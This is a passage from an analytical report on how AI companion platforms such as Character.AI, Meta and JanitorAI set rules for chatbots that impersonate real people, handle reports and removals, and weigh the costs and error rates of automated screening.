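Character.AI does not define "permissible contexts", and the "or" before "outside" makes the rule harder to interpret. Read literally, it means that a satirist who lacks a senator's permission breaks the rule in any context. The words about contexts would then restrict only people who have permission, which would be odd. Endearing, another online service, has nearly the same clause in its terms but joins the conditions with "and", so it forbids only a use that is without permission and also "outside a permissible context such as non-commercial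 parody or public commentary". Under that wording, the satirist's free bot could stay. Character.AI may well intend the same, but creators and moderators cannot tell from its text.

Descriptions of Meta's rules on bots of real people have differed. When Meta launched AI Studio, its tool for making characters, the usage policy let people make an AI version only of themselves, according to Tech.co's *Meta Launches Tool to Create Digital AI Doppelgängers*. NBC News later described a ban on characters depicting real people without their consent, or anyone who had died in the past 100 years. Meta's spokesman then told Reuters that celebrity characters were acceptable with a parody label. A moderator following either of the first two versions would delete an unauthorised Taylor Swift bot, while one following the third would check whether it had a parody label. The 100-year rule is stricter than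 any American publicity law described earlier, and would exclude a history teacher's bot of a union leader who died in 1990.

Cantina, a social app with user-made bots, has two overlapping rules in its *Community Guidelines and Policies*. Creators may not make bots that "impersonate real individuals without their express consent", and they may not depict public figures in a way that is misleading or implies a false endorsement. The second rule would be unnecessary if the first covered every bot of a public figure, so a creator could reasonably conclude that an openly unofficial Swift bot is allowed. Cantina permits parody, but its conditions cover things like the bot's name and description, which don't help a moderator decide whether the replies are satirical.

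JanitorAI's *Harassment* policy allows bots of public figures with "widely recognized celebrity status" and bans bots of private people. It also bans bots of influencers, streamers and sex workers, whom it does not count as celebrities. This nearly reverses the right of publicity, which gives celebrities the strongest claims. The policy would let users copy Sonakshi Sinha, the Bollywood actress who won a court order in Delhi against the site's operator, provided the bot did not degrade her.

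JanitorAI's policy handles evasion better than the others. It covers bots that slightly change the person's name, carry a disclaimer, or look nothing like the person. The "Danni Kings" bot, which tells the life story of the invented singer Dana Reyes under a false name, would break it unless Reyes counts as a celebrity. JanitorAI doesn't say how famous someone must be to count, so if a fan defended the bot by claiming that Reyes was famous, she would have to argue that she wasn't.

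### From discovery to removal

Before a platform can remove a bot, somebody has to find it, usually the person copied or a relative. Natalie Grace Brigham, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Indicator, a publication about online deception, that companion apps seem to rely mainly on reports from the people affected. Drew Crecente learned of the bot of his murdered daughter Jennifer only through a Google alert. Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, objected that a company cannot claim to forbid content that it leaves up until someone hurt by it complains (Futurism).

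Some bots are almost impossible for the person they copy to find. Kieserman and colleagues describe how people who create bots on Character.AI can make them public, private or unlisted. A search would not show private or unlisted bots. Creators also often put several characters into one bot, such as a family or a classroom, so a real teacher could appear in a bot whose title does not mention her.

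The complainant then has to show who they are and that they did not agree. Existing forms for AI likenesses suit photographs and videos better than conversations:

- Google accepts likeness reports only from adults with a personal account, in regions where its selfie check works. The reports cover images and videos made with its Gemini app, and anyone who wants something removed has to use another form.
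- Meta's *Report a photo or video that violates your privacy*, which covers the Meta AI app and its video feed, Vibes, is for people acting for a child under 13 or for someone they legally represent. Meta warns that in most other cases it will not be able to remove a photo on privacy grounds.
- YouTube tells the uploader about the complaint and lets them remove or edit the video. It does not give the uploader the complainant's name without consent.

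A person copied by a text-only bot cannot point to a face or timestamp as evidence. They can send a link and screenshots of the profile and a few replies, but only the platform can see the hidden text that would prove whom the creator had in mind. They also cannot prove that they never gave permission. A fair procedure would accept a signed statement from the complainant, as the NO FAKES bill does, and then ask the creator for a licence, which few fans could produce.

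Character.AI has not publicly committed to a deadline for removing reported bots. Its Safety Center links to support and further information, but the passage that ConductAtlas recorded gives no response time. The company acted fast in Jennifer Crecente's case after her uncle, Brian Crecente, complained on X. It told the Daily Dot that it was deleting the bot "immediately", and the page disappeared while the newspaper was trying to send the bot a question. But Brian Crecente had founded a well-known games site, and reporters were already calling. Someone less prominent who filled in a support form might wait much longer. The Delhi court gave Character.AI and JanitorAI 36 hours to remove the bots of Sinha, which suggests that removal within days is a reasonable standard once somebody has located a bot.

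Character.AI may remove a bot creator's content, issue a warning, suspend the account or ban the creator permanently, but its community guidelines describe no way to appeal, according to ConductAtlas. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to give users reasons for removing their content.

After a platform removes a bot, users can copy the same person again. In a letter, the Crecente family demanded that Character.AI block any attempt to re-create Jennifer, and the Daily Dot wrote that it was unclear how the company could do this. Blocking her full name would stop only bots that use that exact name, and could prevent a living person with the same name from making a bot of herself.

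If each removed bot has a probability *p* of coming back, the person copied will have to send an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) complaints. That is two complaints if *p* is 50% and ten if it is 90%, and somebody has to find each new copy before a complaint can be sent.

### Purges, blocklists and limits on minors

The largest removals have involved fictional characters. In late 2024 Character.AI deleted its Harry Potter and Game of Thrones bots, along with characters from DC comics films and *Looney Tunes*, and some of the deleted bots had millions of chats (Futurism). Warner Bros. Discovery held the film rights to all of them, but Character.AI did not directly answer when asked whether Warner had requested the removals. In 2025 Disney demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters. By 1 October Character.AI had announced that it had done so, according to a news report cited in Kentucky's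 *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over harm to children.

Studios are well placed to get results like these because they own long lists of distinctive names and have lawyers who can threaten one large lawsuit. No single owner holds the rights of all the people copied on Character.AI, and most of those people have ordinary names.

Character.AI told TechRadar that it uses "industry-standard and custom blocklists", updates them regularly, and removes characters both on its own initiative and after reports. The blocklists did not catch altered names such as "Harold Putter", which remained after the 2024 purge. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that the creation form has a keyword filter for slurs and profanity, but they also found a bot described as a "pedophile", a word such a filter might be expected to block. They reported the bot to the company.

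Removals also affect users who have done nothing wrong. Lee and Joseph judged that most of Character.AI is fairly benign fan fiction. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romances with AI, found users complaining that platforms had deleted bots or chats without warning, for reasons the users did not understand. Many asked for or recommended platforms with looser moderation.

Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, counted 489 companion apps in Apple's and Google's stores and tried 30 of them. Fifteen let users upload a picture for a companion's profile, and three let them clone a voice from a recording. One app's feed offered a companion with a real influencer's name and photograph. Linky AI, one of the 30, has more than 10 million downloads and hosts crude copies of at least a dozen well-known people, as Indicator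 reported. Its advertisements on Meta's platforms offered digital girlfriends who look like "a friend, colleague, or ex", so it has little reason to search for impersonation bots.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that users shut out of the big platforms were moving to small, lightly moderated sites, many run by a lone developer. Noé Campo built one such site, Seewa AI, in three weeks and could read every user's conversations. If Character.AI removed every bot of Reyes, some of her imitators would reappear on sites like this. They would probably reach fewer people, but Reyes would have more sites to search and less chance of getting a response.

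Character.AI has also limited which users can chat. In 2025 it restricted access to recognisable characters and figures well beyond Warner's, apparently for minors, and Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* saw this as a possible attempt to limit its legal liability. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat (Fortune, 2025), and the ban took effect the next month. Kentucky alleges that children can get around it by entering a false birthdate. Even a perfectly enforced ban would protect young users but not the people copied, because adults could still talk to the same bots.

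Whoever buys the bankrupt company could change any of this. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the terms that state attorneys general want in any sale. It mentions child safety, age checks, privacy and chatbots posing as doctors, but not copies of real people.

### Two false alarms for every real case

If a platform checked every bot, people like Drew Crecente would not have to find the copies themselves. Whether this is practical depends mainly on how rare impersonation is, which nobody has measured. The calculation below therefore assumes every figure except the number of bots, which *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young Character.AI users, puts at more than 10 million.

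Assume that 1% of 10 million bots, or 100,000, impersonate someone. Assume also that the software catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9.9 million. It will flag 95,000 impersonation bots and 198,000 others. Precision, the share of flagged bots that really break the rule, is

95,000 ÷ (95,000 + 198,000) ≈ 32%

If the platform deleted every flagged bot automatically, two of every three deletions would be mistakes. If moderators checked each one for two minutes, they would need about 9,800 hours. Other assumptions give very different results:

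| Change to the assumptions | Bots flagged | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 293,000 | 32% | 9,800 hours |
| Only 0.1% of bots impersonate someone | 209,300 | 4.5% | 7,000 hours |
| 5% of bots impersonate someone | 665,000 | 71% | 22,200 hours |
| Software wrongly flags 0.2% instead of 2% | 114,800 | 83% | 3,800 hours |
| Software wrongly flags 0.2% but catches only 60% | 79,800 | 75% | 2,700 hours |
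| Each review takes ten minutes | 293,000 | 32% | 48,800 hours |

Because innocent bots are so numerous, precision depends far more on the rate of wrong flags than on the share of impersonators caught. Catching all 100,000 impersonators would raise precision only from 32% to 34%. Cutting wrong flags by 90% would raise it to 83%, but software that strict would probably miss many more impersonators.

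A large company can afford this labour. The 9,800 hours amount to about six people working full time for a year, and the platform has to clear the backlog only once. If creators then added 20,000 bots a day, which is also an assumption, the software would flag about 590 of them, creating 20 hours of work a day.

In two minutes, a reviewer can look at a bot's name, picture and greeting, but often can't decide whether a text-only bot describes someone real. Reviewers also make mistakes, and at a 5% error rate they would delete 9,900 legitimate bots and leave 4,750 impersonation bots online, in addition to the 5,000 the software had missed.

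The 2% rate is also too low for bots that legitimately depict real people, since a licensed bot of Reyes looks just like an unauthorised one. If another 100,000 bots depict real people legitimately, because they are licensed, satirical or historical, software that recognises real people will flag 95,000 of them too, along with 196,000 of the 9.8 million bots that depict no real person. The number of flagged bots then rises to 386,000, precision falls to 25%, and review takes about 12,900 hours.

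Platforms already have this problem with pictures. During Brigham and colleagues' test, Character.AI's video tool blocked a face that the app itself had generated, with the warning "this looks like a real person's photo". It offered to redraw the face in another style, a milder response than deletion and better suited to an uncertain flag. AI Studios, which makes talking avatars, automatically blocks lookalikes of public figures and invites users who merely resemble a celebrity to ask support to unblock them.

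### Which bots should a platform check?

A platform could act only on reports, screen its most-used bots, or screen them all. It could also change its rules to allow bots of real people only if those people have enrolled and agreed, or to ban such bots altogether. The next table compares these options, assuming that 100,000 bots impersonate someone and another 100,000 depict real people legitimately.

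| Strategy | Bots to review | Staff time | Impersonation bots found | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on reports only | 3,000 | 500 hours | 2,000 | Misses whatever nobody reports |
| Screen the most-used bots | 18,100 | 600 hours | 7,600 | Misses little-used bots of private people |
| Screen every bot | 386,000 | 12,900 hours | 95,000 | Reviewers must guess about permission |
| Allow only enrolled people | 386,000 | 14,500 hours | 95,000 | Removes satire and history unless the rule exempts them |
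| Ban real people | 386,000 | 6,400 hours | 95,000 | Removes licensed bots, satire and history |

The row for reports is based on three assumptions: people report 2% of impersonation bots, one report in three is mistaken, and each report takes ten minutes to handle. Reporting is by far the cheapest strategy because the people copied do the searching without pay. It can also help a family like the Crecentes, because the bot copying their daughter had too few chats to be among the most used.

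Screening only the most-used bots would cover most interactions. In Lee and Joseph's data, 1.6% of bots received over 80% of interactions. On a site with 10 million bots, that is 160,000 bots. Because celebrities attract users, the table assumes that 5% of these impersonate someone and another 5% depict someone legitimately. The software would find only 7,600 of the site's 100,000 impersonation bots, but if chats with impersonation bots are as concentrated as chats in general, those 7,600 would account for about three quarters of them. Moderators could spend half an hour on each flagged bot, and ask its creator for proof, in less time than screening the whole site would take at two minutes per flagged bot.

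Enrolment gives reviewers a register to consult, so they no longer have to guess whether a bot has permission. It does not reduce the searching, because the platform still has to find bots that copy people who have not enrolled. The extra hours in the table are for checking the identities of 10,000 people at ten minutes each.

A ban simplifies the reviewer's question still further, to whether the bot depicts a real person, so the table allows one minute for each bot. The ban also raises the software's measured precision without improving the software. The same 386,000 flags now include 190,000 violations instead of 95,000, so precision rises from 25% to 49%, but the additional "correct" removals are bots like the licensed singer, the satirised senator and the teacher's union leader. JanitorAI's policy is a partial ban of this kind. Its treatment of private people is the easiest part to defend,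 because few people have a good reason to publish a bot of a nurse who has not agreed, whereas many have a reason to publish one of a politician.

The most sensible approach for a large platform is to ban unauthorised bots of private people, act promptly on reports, and regularly screen popular bots, with moderators checking permission. Under the table's assumptions, handling the reports and screening would take about 1,100 hours. Screening every bot makes sense only for narrow signals with few false alarms, such as a re-upload of a picture or voice clip the platform has already removed.

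None of these strategies would catch a general assistant that plays a real person on request, because there is no separate bot to flag or report. Cole reported that Meta's Muse did this in sexual chats. A company would have to train the assistant to refuse, or monitor its conversations.

### Which numbers would show that a rule works?

Companies usually publish the number of items they removed. That number is hard to interpret because it rises if moderators become more thorough, if users make more impersonation bots, or if the software deletes more bots that broke no rules.

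The Digital Services Act requires services to report more detail, including how many notices they received, how quickly they typically acted and how accurate their automated tools were. The first reports in a common format appeared in February 2026, according to the European Commission. Chatbot companies can produce such reports. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* covers its European users from February to December 2024, but Character.AI does not appear to have published one. Even a complete report would leave out whatever the company had missed.

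The share of chats that involve impersonation bots would be more informative, because it includes the bots that remain and gives more weight to those people use most. A platform could draw 10,000 chats at random and have reviewers check whether the bot in each one copied a real person without permission. If 300 did, the estimate would be 3%, with a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point. Repeating the check six months after a new rule took effect would reliably detect a fall to 2%.

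Reviewers would need to know only which bot each chat was with, so they would not have to read users' sensitive conversations. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026) reported that in November, 42 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to stop Character.AI from selling its users' chat histories.

A bot of a private person would barely affect this measure. The bot of Jennifer Crecente had at least 69 chats, too few to noticeably change a percentage on a site with 20 million monthly users. For people like her, the platform should publish how long it takes to remove a reported bot, how many chats the bot had before then, and how often a copy reappears within a month. To show the harm to creators, it should also publish how many removals it reversed on appeal, which would require an appeal process.
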